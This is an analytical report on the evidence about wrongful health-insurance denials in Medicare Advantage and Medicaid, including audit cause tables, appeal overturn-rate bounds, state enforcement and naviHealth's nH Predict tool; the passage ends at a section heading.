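The inspectors described each wrongful denial in an appendix and assigned it one or more of six causes. Adding these up gives the nearest thing to a measured mix of causes in the public evidence:

| Cause | Wrongful payment denials (26) | Wrongful authorization refusals (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly programmed or not updated | 16 | 0 |
| Human error in manual review | 8 | 1 |
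| Insurer's clinical criteria went beyond Medicare's | 1 | 17 |
| Insurer demanded documents it didn't need | 0 | 9 |
| Insurer misjudged Medicare's coverage rules | 1 | 9 |
| Insurer misapplied its own rule | 3 | 0 |

Nine of the denials had two causes, so the columns add up to more than 26 and 30.

Among the payments, software errors were twice as common as human ones. The software errors were ordinary faults in claims systems, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that AI was involved. One system failed to link an authorization number to the bill for a wheelchair. Another denied payment for laboratory work based on a contract that had already ended. An insurer calculated the distance of an ambulance trip by ground instead of by air, which put the trip outside the coverage area. The provider resubmitted that $2,627 claim six times. A competent clerk applying the same rules to the same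 files would have paid these claims, so they are unusually clear examples of software changing the outcome.

The human errors were just as simple. A claims analyst denied an entire $4,043 bill for breast reconstruction when only a few line items weren't covered. A reviewer denied payment for a $6,218 hospital stay, citing missing records that the insurer already had.

The inspectors thought software errors could do more harm, because a system repeats the same mistake until someone notices. One insurer was supposed to have a person check claims from providers with more than one tax number. Its system didn't send the claims for checking and picked the wrong number for a physical therapy provider, who then appeared to be out of network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

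The eight human errors involved more money than the 16 software errors, about $10,900 compared with about $7,500. Two large bills account for most of the $10,900, so the comparison is fragile, but it fits what we would expect if insurers leave small claims to software and give larger ones to staff.

Human and software errors are also harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. In one case, someone had marked an in-network doctor as out of network. The inspectors recorded this as human error, though software may well have issued the denial that followed. In another, an insurer refused a Botox injection and asked for records that were already in the file. The inspectors classed this as a request for needless documents, but this is hard to tell apart from overlooking a document, which they counted elsewhere as human error.

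They also warned that there were too few cases to project the causes to all denials. The sampling adds to the uncertainty. A single insurer issued more than half of the payment denials on the lists, but only 31 of its cases were eligible, so each represents about 2,100 denials, compared with about 140 for a case from the five insurers with the fewest payment denials. If most of that insurer's wrongful denials were human errors, the true mix could be quite different. With that caveat, applying the unweighted proportions to the 18 percent estimate would attribute about 11 percent of all real payment denials to software errors and about 6 percent to human errors.

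None of the 56 wrongful denials counts as a provider's error, because the list included only requests that met the rules. But the insurer blamed paperwork for 16 of the 26 payment denials, citing a missing authorization, a missing document or a late claim. Twelve of the 16 were about authorization, which the insurer had already granted in nine cases and didn't require in the other three. The payment notices for these twelve probably carried code 197 or a similar code, so anyone counting denials by reason code would have attributed the insurer's mistakes to providers.

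### Criteria stricter than Medicare's

The refused authorizations had a different mix of causes. In 17 of the 30 wrongful refusals, the insurer had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain. The inspectors attributed none of the 30 to a software error.

One of these patients, a 64-year-old with a pacemaker and heart valve disease, had chest pain and shortness of breath. The insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an x-ray first. The physician panel thought the scan was needed to rule out an aneurysm, and under Medicare's policy on CT scans, no general rule requires other tests first. Another insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years.

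Of the audit's findings, these refusals come closest to deliberate policy, though the files don't show why the insurers adopted the criteria. Whether the refusals were wrongful was in dispute. Medicare's manual let insurers use their own criteria if these were "no more restrictive" than Medicare's. CMS officials told the inspectors that a criterion was acceptable if it rested on evidence and didn't contradict Medicare's rules, but the inspectors couldn't tell which of the 17 met that standard. If CMS had accepted all 17, only 13 of the 30 refusals would still have been clearly wrongful, which could cut the 13 percent estimate by more than half.

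In nine of those 13, the insurer misjudged what Medicare covers, and five of those nine denials were for stays in a nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital. One patient had a broken thigh bone, heart and lung disease, and pneumonia after surgery. The insurer refused to cover a rehabilitation hospital and suggested a nursing facility or care at home, but the physician panel thought the patient needed close supervision by a doctor. In 2018, the average rehabilitation stay cost traditional Medicare $20,124, compared with $11,592 for a nursing facility and $3,089 for home health care. The inspectors noted that this difference might lead insurers to scrutinize requests for rehabilitation stays more. The inspectors had no category for advice from a prediction tool. If a reviewer had followed an overly optimistic forecast, their table would list the case as a misjudged coverage rule.

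Insurers eventually reversed 23 of the 26 wrongful payment denials but only 10 of the 30 wrongful authorization refusals, probably because the payment errors were mostly matters of fact. A screenshot of the hospital's authorization can largely settle a payment dispute, but two doctors can still disagree about whether a patient needs a rehabilitation hospital. The 18 percent figure for payment denials has a wider confidence interval than the 13 percent figure for authorization refusals, but the judgments behind it are less debatable.

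Both figures describe June 2019, before the 2024 rules on coverage criteria and before insurers could use current language models. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists all three of the inspectors' recommendations as implemented. By September 2023, CMS had issued guidance on insurers' clinical criteria; by December 2024, it had directed insurers to deal with manual and system errors; and by July 2025, it had updated its own audit methods. These steps don't establish that insurers now make fewer mistakes.

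### Did most denials follow the rules?

Insurers can point out that the same audit found about 87 percent of refused authorizations and 82 percent of refused payments to be within the rules. They can add that Medicare Advantage insurers refused only 5 percent of authorization requests and 9.5 percent of payment requests in 2018. At those rates, wrongful refusals would be about 0.7 percent of authorization requests and between 1 and 2 percent of payment requests, depending on how many of the payment denials were real. In its comments on the draft, CMS noted that traditional Medicare's payment denial rate was comparable to the 9.5 percent.

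This is reasonable evidence against the view that most denials are wrongful. It is less precise than it sounds, since the confidence interval for the share of payment denials that were correct runs from 73 to 88 percent. It also does little to show how many denials come from software, paperwork or policy.

Suppose a clinic files a claim one day after the deadline in its contract, and the insurer's software denies it with no human involved. The clinic loses the whole fee, even though nobody doubts that the patient needed the treatment. A coding specialist would have to mark the denial as correct because the claim was late. But the denial was also fully automated, resulted from a trivial filing error, and enforced a deadline in a contract that the insurer probably drafted.

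The audit can't show how common such cases are. For the 268 administrative files, the reviewers did not need to ask whether the patient needed the care. They also traced causes only for the denials they judged wrongful. For the other 82 percent of refused payments, the published results don't show whether a clinic never sent its notes or only left out a single code, or whether software or an examiner made the decision. That 82 percent includes any mistakes by providers and any correct denials that would not have happened if the insurer had reviewed fewer requests.

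### Medicaid insurers and their state overseers

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2023 report on Medicaid, *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans*, covers 115 insurers in 37 states, all belonging to seven parent companies. It uses data from the insurers and a survey of state officials, not a new review of files.

These insurers refused 12.5 percent of prior authorization requests in 2019, more than twice the 5.7 percent in Medicare Advantage. Their rates ranged from 2 to 41 percent. Twelve insurers refused more than a quarter of requests, and seven of them belonged to Molina Healthcare. State rules alone can't explain the spread, because California, Georgia and Michigan each had one insurer below 10 percent and another above 25 percent. Company policy or poor performance could explain it, but the inspectors couldn't tell which because they didn't review the files.

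Most states couldn't have determined it either, because only 13 of the 37 regularly reviewed a sample of denials to see whether they were appropriate. Nine did so only after a complaint or a known problem, 13 never did, and two didn't answer the question. Fifteen states didn't use data on denials for oversight, and seven of those had at least one insurer that denied more than a quarter of requests.

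Several of the states that did look found that insurers had wrongly refused care, including drug treatment, hospital care and health screening for children. State officials also described systemic faults at some insurers, which let unqualified or poorly trained staff decide requests, applied the wrong criteria, or refused requests without first asking for missing information. In one state, auditors found that unqualified people had made final denials without review by a medical director.

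All of these are failures of people or management. Software may also have played a part, but the inspectors didn't ask the states about it. The inspectors recommended that CMS require every state to review a sample of denials regularly, and CMS did not say whether it agreed.

### Later federal audits

CMS conducts yearly program audits of Medicare Advantage and Medicare drug plans. Its auditors review samples of denials but, according to the inspector general, don't calculate what share were wrongful. The published results therefore list faults without showing how common each one is.

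CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* covers companies with 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members. It describes the same two main errors as the 2022 audit: reviewers overlooked clinical information that should have led to approval, and a "system logic error" led an insurer to issue denials by accident. One company changed its pharmacy claims contractor and failed to pass on its file of active authorizations, so patients couldn't get medicines it had already approved. Other companies fixed faulty eligibility data but never went back to the claims they had rejected because of it, so those denials remained in place.

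The 2024 audits were also the first to test the new limits on insurers' use of their own clinical criteria, which were the largest cause of wrongful refusals in the 2022 audit. CMS found that companies generally followed Medicare's coverage policies, but it warned readers not to draw conclusions from the first year. The result is mildly encouraging, but it can't be compared with the 17 cases from 2019 because CMS gave no count.

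A contract dispute reduced the number of audits CMS could carry out in 2025, but its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes several small technical faults that cut patients off. At one company, weekend processing of eligibility files temporarily ended people's active coverage. At another, a system update broke the logic that recognized duplicate requests, and the system then mishandled appeals. CMS attributed many of the year's failures to operational breakdowns rather than to companies misunderstanding the rules.

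In 2025, CMS advised companies to give reviewers complete clinical records so that they don't refuse necessary care "based only on abbreviated summaries of medical records". This advice may reflect the spread of AI tools. Mello and colleagues saw the same risk in summaries written by language models. CMS did not say whether its auditors had found such a case, or whether it meant summaries written by people or by software.

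Federal fines are a poor guide to how often insurers wrongly refuse care. CMS imposed 14 penalties for 2024, totaling $2.9 million, and 14 for 2025, totaling $1.5 million. Each year's penalties covered 18 violations, most of them for charging patients too much. Six of the 2024 violations involved wrongly denied or delayed drugs, and two involved drug requests that companies had misclassified. Only one 2025 violation involved rejected drugs. No violation in either year was specifically for refusing to authorize a scan, an operation or a hospital stay.

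### State examinations and the search for algorithms

State insurance regulators use market conduct examinations to inspect the files of the companies they license. These examinations cover many private plans that federal Medicare audits don't, but not employer plans that pay their own claims.

Pennsylvania's examination of Aetna's conduct between October 2021 and December 2022 gives the clearest account of causes. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Protects Consumers, Fines Aetna $550,000* reports that Aetna improperly denied claims because of poor internal communication about prior approvals and patients' other insurance. This resembles the most common pattern among the wrongful payment denials of 2019, in which one part of an insurer approved the care and another refused the bill for lack of approval. The state ordered Aetna to reprocess the claims, pay members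 what it owed with interest, and improve its internal systems. Examiners also found incomplete claim files, especially for autism services, which would make it harder to establish later why Aetna denied a claim.

Other states have penalized insurers for claims handling but published little about the causes in their announcements. New Hampshire fined two affiliated insurers $420,000 in August 2026 over claims processing, appeals and external reviews, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Hampshire fines Anthem and Matthew Thornton Health Plan* (2026). In Maine, Anthem agreed to pay $100,000 after an examination. Optometry Times' *Anthem agrees to pay $100,000 civil penalty* reports that optometrists had filed a complaint accusing the company of not using standard coding rules when it processed claims. If they were right, correctly coded claims could have failed because the insurer's edits were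 nonstandard. The size of a fine doesn't help rank the causes, because regulators often combine several kinds of violation in one penalty.

Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 in March 2026 over a policy of automatic downcoding, according to WKSK's *Health News* (2026). This small fine is the closest thing to a penalty for automation itself. Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the one on the bill, so it is a partial denial. The regulator objected that state law did not allow the policy. The case involves both software and deliberate policy, since Cigna chose the rule and a system applied it. The short account does not include the number of affected claims.

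Published examinations from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to include any count of denials made or influenced by an algorithm. Maryland's law on such denials is unusually explicit. Kwei explains in *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation from the state's insurance regulator, that only a physician, or a panel that includes one, may refuse care as unnecessary, and that since 2025 the law has also barred AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care. The presentation contains no figures on how often insurers use such tools in refusals. Maryland's examiners are still testing a method, drafted by the national association of state regulators, for evaluating insurers' AI systems.

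## What an overturned appeal shows

Because there are so few audits, people often judge denials by what happens on appeal. Medicare Advantage patients win most of the appeals they file. Many commentators conclude from this that most denials are wrong, and some also conclude that the system that produced them, often an algorithm, must be faulty.

Henry argues in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association, that many patients who didn't appeal would probably have received the care if they had. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit nursing homes and other services for older people, blames software. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, it asks why insurers are allowed to keep using contractors whose algorithms "get the decision wrong with this level of frequency".

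Either conclusion could be true, but an overturn rate alone can't establish it. Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, so the ones they don't appeal may be different. An insurer may reverse a denial because it received documents it didn't have the first time, or because it decided that fighting the appeal wasn't worth it. The outcome also doesn't show whether software was involved in the denial.

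### The June 2026 reports

Both articles responded to two reports that the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published on June 11, 2026. The inspectors studied June 2024 requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers for admission to post-acute care. These insurers covered 29.3 million people, or 86 percent of the program's members.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) deals with skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* deals with two more expensive settings. Rehabilitation hospitals provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, for more than 25 days on average. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers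 Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the main results together and adds what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023:

| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Average payment per stay | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |

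Individual insurers denied between 0.4 and 23 percent of requests for nursing facility care. For-profit plans denied 13 percent of requests and nonprofit plans 8 percent, according to LeadingAge. Insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else.

NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of the nursing facility requests for various insurers. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers' own staff and 9 percent for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97 percent.

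For the other two settings, Snowbeck (2026), in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, compares the three largest insurers with the rest:

| Insurer | Long-term care hospital requests denied | Rehabilitation hospital requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| CVS Health (Aetna) | 80% | 51% |
| The other 16 insurers | 42% | 41% |

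The 95 percent figure, which got the most attention, comes from the setting where insurers denied the smallest share of requests. Out of 1,000 nursing facility requests, insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21. Out of 1,000 requests for a long-term care hospital, insurers denied 650, patients appealed 234 and insurers reversed 84. A request for a long-term care hospital was therefore about four times as likely to end in a denial that the insurer later reversed, even though the overturn rate was much lower.

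HHS OIG wrote that the overturn rates indicate that "some" patients were refused necessary care and raise concerns about the denials nobody appealed. According to Healthcare Dive, the inspectors acknowledged that their data can't show whether denials were inappropriate. They plan to examine a sample of case files next.

### How many denials could be wrong

Suppose for now that every reversal means the denial was wrong, and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. Out of 1,000 nursing facility denials, patients appealed 180. Insurers reversed 171 and upheld 9. Nobody reviewed the other 820, so the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17.1 percent, if all 820 were right, to 99.1 percent, if all 820 were wrong.

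The same calculation works for any set of appeals. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the overturn rate, then:

- the lowest possible share of wrong denials is *a* × *r*
- the highest possible share is 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

| Refused requests | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
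| Rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The last two rows use KFF's figures, which count partial reversals as overturned. In Medicare Advantage, 11.5 percent of the 4.1 million refusals were appealed, or about 470,000, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of those. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so.

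The gap between the lowest and highest figures always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rate moves the range up or down but doesn't narrow it. For nursing facilities, the gap is 82 percentage points, and it would still be 82 if insurers had overturned half of the appeals. In every row, the data are consistent with either most denials being wrong or most being right.

An independent audit provides a check for one year, 2019. That year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage refusals, and insurers overturned more than 80 percent of those. By the same calculation, at least 6 percent and possibly more than 98 percent of that year's refusals were wrong. The audit, HHS OIG (2022), put the wrongful share in June at 13.3 percent, much closer to the bottom of the range. Applying the 80 percent overturn rate to all refusals would have overstated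 the wrongful share about sixfold.

The true share for nursing facilities in 2024 may be further above the minimum. The audit covered all kinds of services, and several of the wrongful denials in it were for nursing facility care.

### Who appeals

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which is the usual reason to distrust overturn rates. Traditional Medicare's figures for 2022 fit this idea. Patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5 percent of refusals for medical equipment and similar supplies, and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 percent of refusals for non-emergency ambulance trips, and won 26.3 percent. Perhaps equipment suppliers appeal only when they are nearly certain to win, though the rules for equipment and ambulance trips also differ.

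In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent. If the strongest cases had already been on appeal in 2019, the added ones should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen noticeably. Comparing insurers doesn't reveal a simple pattern either. Kaiser's members appealed the smallest share of refusals, 1.6 percent, and also had the lowest success rate, 51 percent. At Centene the overturn rate was 95.5 percent. So Henry may well be right that many more patients would win if they appealed, at least among those who came close to appealing, but it's a much bigger step to assume the same about everyone.

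People also give up on strong cases. An appeal over a nursing facility took six days on average, and 17 percent of patients waited ten days or more, usually in the hospital. A patient might go home with less care instead of waiting, even if the denial was plainly wrong. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal, and that relatives who are new to the process may have to do it for them.

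Shryock (2025), in *Low-income patients face uphill battle when fighting health insurance denials*, describes a study of privately insured adults that used 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. Poorer patients had more claims denied and were less likely to challenge a denial successfully. According to UMass Amherst, the researchers found no link between education and contesting a denial, but they couldn't see whether the patient or the provider had started each challenge. If billing offices handled most of the challenges, the results may reflect where poorer patients get their care more than how persistent they are.

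The denials that nobody appeals could therefore be better founded than the others, or worse. Nobody can tell which without opening the files.

### Why an insurer reverses itself

A hospital might win an appeal by attaching a therapist's notes that it left out of the original request. The denial and the reversal could then both be correct, given the information available when each was made.

According to Connole, AHIP says that this often causes reversals and that the June 2026 reports ignored it. AHIP gave no figures, and the inspectors had no data on why insurers denied requests or later reversed the denials. A patient's condition can also get worse between the request and the appeal. Yaver suggests that insurers should have to explain each reversal, so that regulators could tell which denials were wrong from the start and which involved a billing error or a change in the patient's condition.

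The 2019 figures allow a rough test of AHIP's explanation. The audit estimated that 343 of 12,273 refusals, or 2.8 percent, were both wrongful and reversed within three months. Across Medicare Advantage that year, insurers reversed at least 6 percent of refusals on appeal. If the two figures are comparable, the inspectors would have considered more than half of the reversed refusals correct. The comparison is weak, because the 343 is a projection from no more than ten files and covers a single week at 15 insurers. But it suggests that new information, or something other than insurer error, may explain many reversals.

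Missing paperwork probably doesn't explain all overturned denials. For rehabilitation hospitals, overturn rates ranged from 14 percent at one insurer to 86 percent at another. Hospitals are unlikely to send such different paperwork to different insurers, unless the insurers ask for different things. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought nursing home residents could go back to their nursing home and get occasional nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others thought that some residents were too impaired to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. Those are judgments about what care to cover and don't involve missing forms.

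An insurer may also reverse a denial without believing the denial was wrong. If it upholds the denial, an independent reviewer hears the case next. KFF notes that losing at that stage lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score, so an insurer might prefer to reverse the decision itself, especially if it expects few patients to appeal.

The numbers for UnitedHealth fit this explanation. According to Healthcare Dive, the company received 42 percent of the nursing facility appeals and overturned 99.7 percent of them. Either nearly every appealed denial was clearly wrong, or UnitedHealth was granting these appeals more or less automatically. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate of 95 percent largely to UnitedHealth, but the other insurers must have overturned almost 92 percent to produce that average.

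An insurer can save money by denying claims even if it grants every appeal. Out of 100 nursing facility denials, about 18 lead to an appeal. At $16,000 a stay, granting all 18 costs $288,000, while the other 82 stays would have cost $1.3 million. The actual saving is smaller, because the insurer may have to pay for home care or therapy instead, and some of those patients might return to hospital. The insurer can save money this way whether the denials were right or wrong, so a very high overturn rate doesn't establish which they were.

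By the same reasoning, an insurer should resist harder when more money is at stake, and insurers did overturn far fewer denials for long-term care hospitals, which cost $43,000 a stay. But the cost might not be the reason. Doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a patient needs a hospital with more intensive care or could manage in a nursing facility, and insurers may be more confident in their first decision in such disputes.

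An upheld denial isn't always right either, because the insurer is reviewing its own decision. For example, Cigna upheld its denial of Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, but an independent reviewer later reversed it. So the highest figures in the table above could be too low, just as the lowest could be too high.

### From a wrong denial to a faulty algorithm

LeadingAge's argument about software depends on naviHealth's 97 percent overturn rate, which looks less distinctive when compared with the rate for other denials. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, so it issued about 58 percent of nursing facility denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as others, insurers must have overturned about 92 percent of the denials that didn't involve naviHealth. Insurers' own staff issued many of those. If a 97 percent overturn rate proved that an algorithm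 was at fault, a 92 percent rate would be nearly as strong evidence against the people and systems at other companies.

NaviHealth's higher denial rate is somewhat better evidence that it works differently. But the higher rate could come from its software, stricter instructions to its reviewers or the mix of patients at the insurers that hire it. HHS OIG questioned whether contractors get enough training and oversight, which is mostly a concern about people and management.

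The reports also cover only decisions about whether a patient can enter a nursing facility, while nH Predict is best known for its role in deciding how long the stay should last. LeadingAge says that facilities have to submit an average of two to four further requests per stay to continue coverage, and the inspectors didn't study those requests.

Overturn rates can be just as high when software plays little part in the decision. UMR, for example, allegedly lost 98 percent of appeals over its emergency room denials.

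The best-known version of this argument is the claim that nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate," made by the plaintiffs in a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth. According to Snowbeck, UnitedHealth replies that only medical directors make coverage decisions. The 90 percent is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent, depending on how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrong.

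The 0.2 percent figure may be much too low for these patients, since people appealed 18 percent of refused nursing facility admissions in 2024. If they also appealed 18 percent of decisions to end a stay and won 90 percent of those appeals, at least 16 percent of the denials would be wrong, assuming every reversal means an error. That would be a serious problem, but it's far from 90 percent, and it wouldn't be the tool's error rate. To measure that rate, someone would have to compare the discharge dates the tool predicted with the dates when patients were ready to leave.

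Patients don't always win appeals over when a stay should end. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* followed 453 short-term admissions at one nursing facility. Forty-seven patients appealed their discharge, and 36 of them lost their final appeal. With only one facility studied and 20 of the 47 patients in traditional Medicare, the result can't refute the allegation about UnitedHealth, but it does show how much the overturn rate can depend on the type of dispute.

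### What independent reviewers decide

External review avoids one of these problems, because an outside reviewer has no reason to concede a case just to save money. But the denials that reach external review are an even less representative sample. KFF found that consumers in marketplace plans appeal fewer than 1 percent of denials to the insurer, so very few could reach external review.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 51,236 external reviews from 2019 to 2023 in California, New York, Oregon and Washington, the four states that publish suitable data. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reports that reviewers overturned 46 percent of the denials. They overturned most in California but fewer than a third in Washington.

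The researchers looked closely at genetic tests. Reviewers overturned 30 percent of denials for cancer-related tests, from 7.3 percent for melanoma to 54.8 percent for ovarian cancer. The researchers suggested that a high rate might mean an insurer's coverage policy has fallen behind the medical evidence. In that case, the insurer's staff or software could have applied the policy correctly, and the mistake would lie with whoever wrote it or failed to update it.

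A larger study of New York alone appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2026. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts* reports that reviewers overturned 46.7 percent of 51,394 appeals closed between May 2019 and December 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, the overturn rate rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, while the number of appeals also rose. The rate varied by insurer, from about 36 percent at MetroPlus to 85 percent at Centers Plan for Healthy Living.

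The rise might mean that insurers are denying more care that they should cover, or it might reflect a change in the kinds of cases. Reviewers overturned 78.4 percent of the 6,469 denials of home health care, and without those the overall rate would have been about 42 percent. A few thousand more home care appeals in recent years could have raised the rate noticeably, even if insurers' decisions had been no worse. Different mixes of services could also explain part of the gap between insurers.

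The researchers assumed a reversal was the right decision. One of them, Joseph Dov Bruch, acknowledged that reviewers may have had information the insurer lacked. The study didn't examine what caused the denials, but the researchers listed human and technical errors, outdated claims systems, unclear coverage rules and inappropriate behavior by insurers as possible causes. So even the most detailed external review data available can't show whether a denial came from software, a paperwork error or insurer policy.

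Two programs in California show how far overturn rates can differ within one state:

| California program | Year | Reviews completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health plan members | 2024 | 5,204 | About 73% received the service |
| Injured workers | 2025 | 152,351 | Reviewers overturned 10.2% of denials |

The first row comes from the *2024 Annual Report* of California's DMHC, the state's main health plan regulator. Its 73 percent is the share of members who got what they had asked for. That may include cases where the plan reversed its denial before the reviewers decided, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of reviewers' decisions that favored members.

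The second row covers workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treating injuries at work. The overturn rate comes from Insurance Journal's *California Independent Medical Review Overturns 10.2% of Treatment Requests* (2026), and the number of decisions from California DIR's *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). This program made about 29 times as many decisions as the one in the first row. If injured workers and their doctors appeal almost routinely, many weak cases will reach the reviewers, and the overturn rate will be low. But the two programs cover different patients and apply different treatment guidelines, so workers' compensation insurers may instead make fewer mistakes.

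Some politicians want to penalize insurers for high overturn rates. A bill in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session proposed fining a health plan if it lost more than half of its independent reviews in any one category of care, a threshold originally set at 40 percent. Such a rule gives plans a reason to correct bad denials early, but it could also penalize the wrong plan. A plan that refuses very few requests but loses 6 of 10 reviews would be fined, while one that refuses thousands and loses 49 of 100 would not.

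### Appeals written by AI

Few people appeal, partly because writing an appeal takes time and some knowledge of the rules. AI tools can now do much of the writing, and Semuels encourages patients to use them. If more people appeal as a result, the overturn rate could change a great deal even if insurers decide claims the same way as before.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrong, and reviewers always reach the right answer. At first people appeal 100 denials, 80 of which are wrong, so the overturn rate is 80 percent. Then a free tool leads to another 300 appeals, 120 of them against wrong denials. Reviewers have now overturned 200 of the 400 appealed denials, and the rate falls to 50 percent. The insurer's decisions are the same as before, but it could present the lower rate as proof that they had improved.

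The extra appeals would still help anyone trying to measure errors, because they narrow the possible share of wrong denials from 8 to 98 percent before the tool to 20 to 80 percent afterward. The lower overturn rate makes the insurer look better, even though the number of denials proven wrong more than doubles.

Other tools could raise the overturn rate by helping people choose which denials to fight. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, used past external appeals in New York and California to train models that predict from a short case description whether a new appeal will succeed. The models can also classify a description as insufficient, such as "My hospital stay was denied". For some kinds of denial, the outcome of an appeal is fairly predictable. In state-regulated commercial plans in California, for example, reviewers overturned more than 80 percent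 of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug.

If patients appealed only when a forecast was favorable, they would win more often, and the overturn rate would be an even weaker guide to the denials they didn't appeal. A forecasting model trained on past appeals also has no examples of the kinds of denial that people never appeal, so it may be least reliable for patients in situations where appeals have been rare. Gartner warns that outcomes can depend on the contract, the patient's medical history and the law in force, which a short description may leave out.

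Hospitals and billing companies can use similar tools on a larger scale. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that searches past claims with the same denial codes and lists what worked. Its examples include correcting the place of service, fixing an invalid code and attaching a doctor's notes or an itemized bill. Most of these strategies correct or add to the original claim. If billing offices adopt such tools widely, more reversals will come from corrected paperwork, and fewer will show that the insurer made a mistake.

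It isn't clear which of these effects will be largest. In New York, the overturn rate rose along with the number of appeals through 2025, which we wouldn't expect if AI had mainly brought in weaker cases. But the published figures don't identify which appeals were written with AI, so we can't tell whether AI contributed to either increase.

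## Whether a prediction tool raised denials of nursing care

Neither a high denial rate nor a high overturn rate shows what an insurer would have decided without its software. nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for forecasting nursing stays, has the most public evidence on this point. Senate investigators obtained internal documents about it, patients and their families have sued over it, and naviHealth managers have described it under oath.

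### What the tool estimates

The most detailed description of nH Predict comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements attached. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, explained that the tool bases its estimates on the past stays of similar patients. Its report estimates the length of the stay, the intensity of therapy, how much function the patient will regain, the chance of a return to hospital and how much help the patient will need afterward. It also shows where similar patients went after their stays. All the data come from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

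A record of past stays shows when patients left, which may not be when they were ready to leave. A model trained on such records would tend to predict stays that are too short if insurers stopped paying too early for some patients, or too long if facilities kept patients longer than necessary because they were being paid. Druga did not say whether naviHealth corrects for either problem.

An average can also be a poor prediction for an individual patient. If half of a group of similar patients go home after 10 days and the other half after 23, the average stay is 16.5 days, which is 6.5 days off for every patient.

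The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) includes a real prediction of about this length. A patient entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019, and naviHealth's report projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. This match doesn't prove that the prediction determined when coverage ended, because an accurate forecast would also match the day the patient was ready to leave. Patients who recovered more slowly than predicted provide a better test. If their coverage also tended to end on the predicted day, the tool was probably influencing decisions.

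According to Druga, staff use the report mainly for planning. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stays. A coordinator might see that a patient is likely to go home in two weeks and start arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. The coordinator also uses the prediction to help decide when to check whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. At each check, the coordinator collects records from the facility and can approve more days, but can't refuse them. A coordinator who can't approve more days refers the case to one of naviHealth's medical directors. These physicians, about 122 in all, also handle requests for admission, and only they can end coverage.

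### Two accounts of how staff use it

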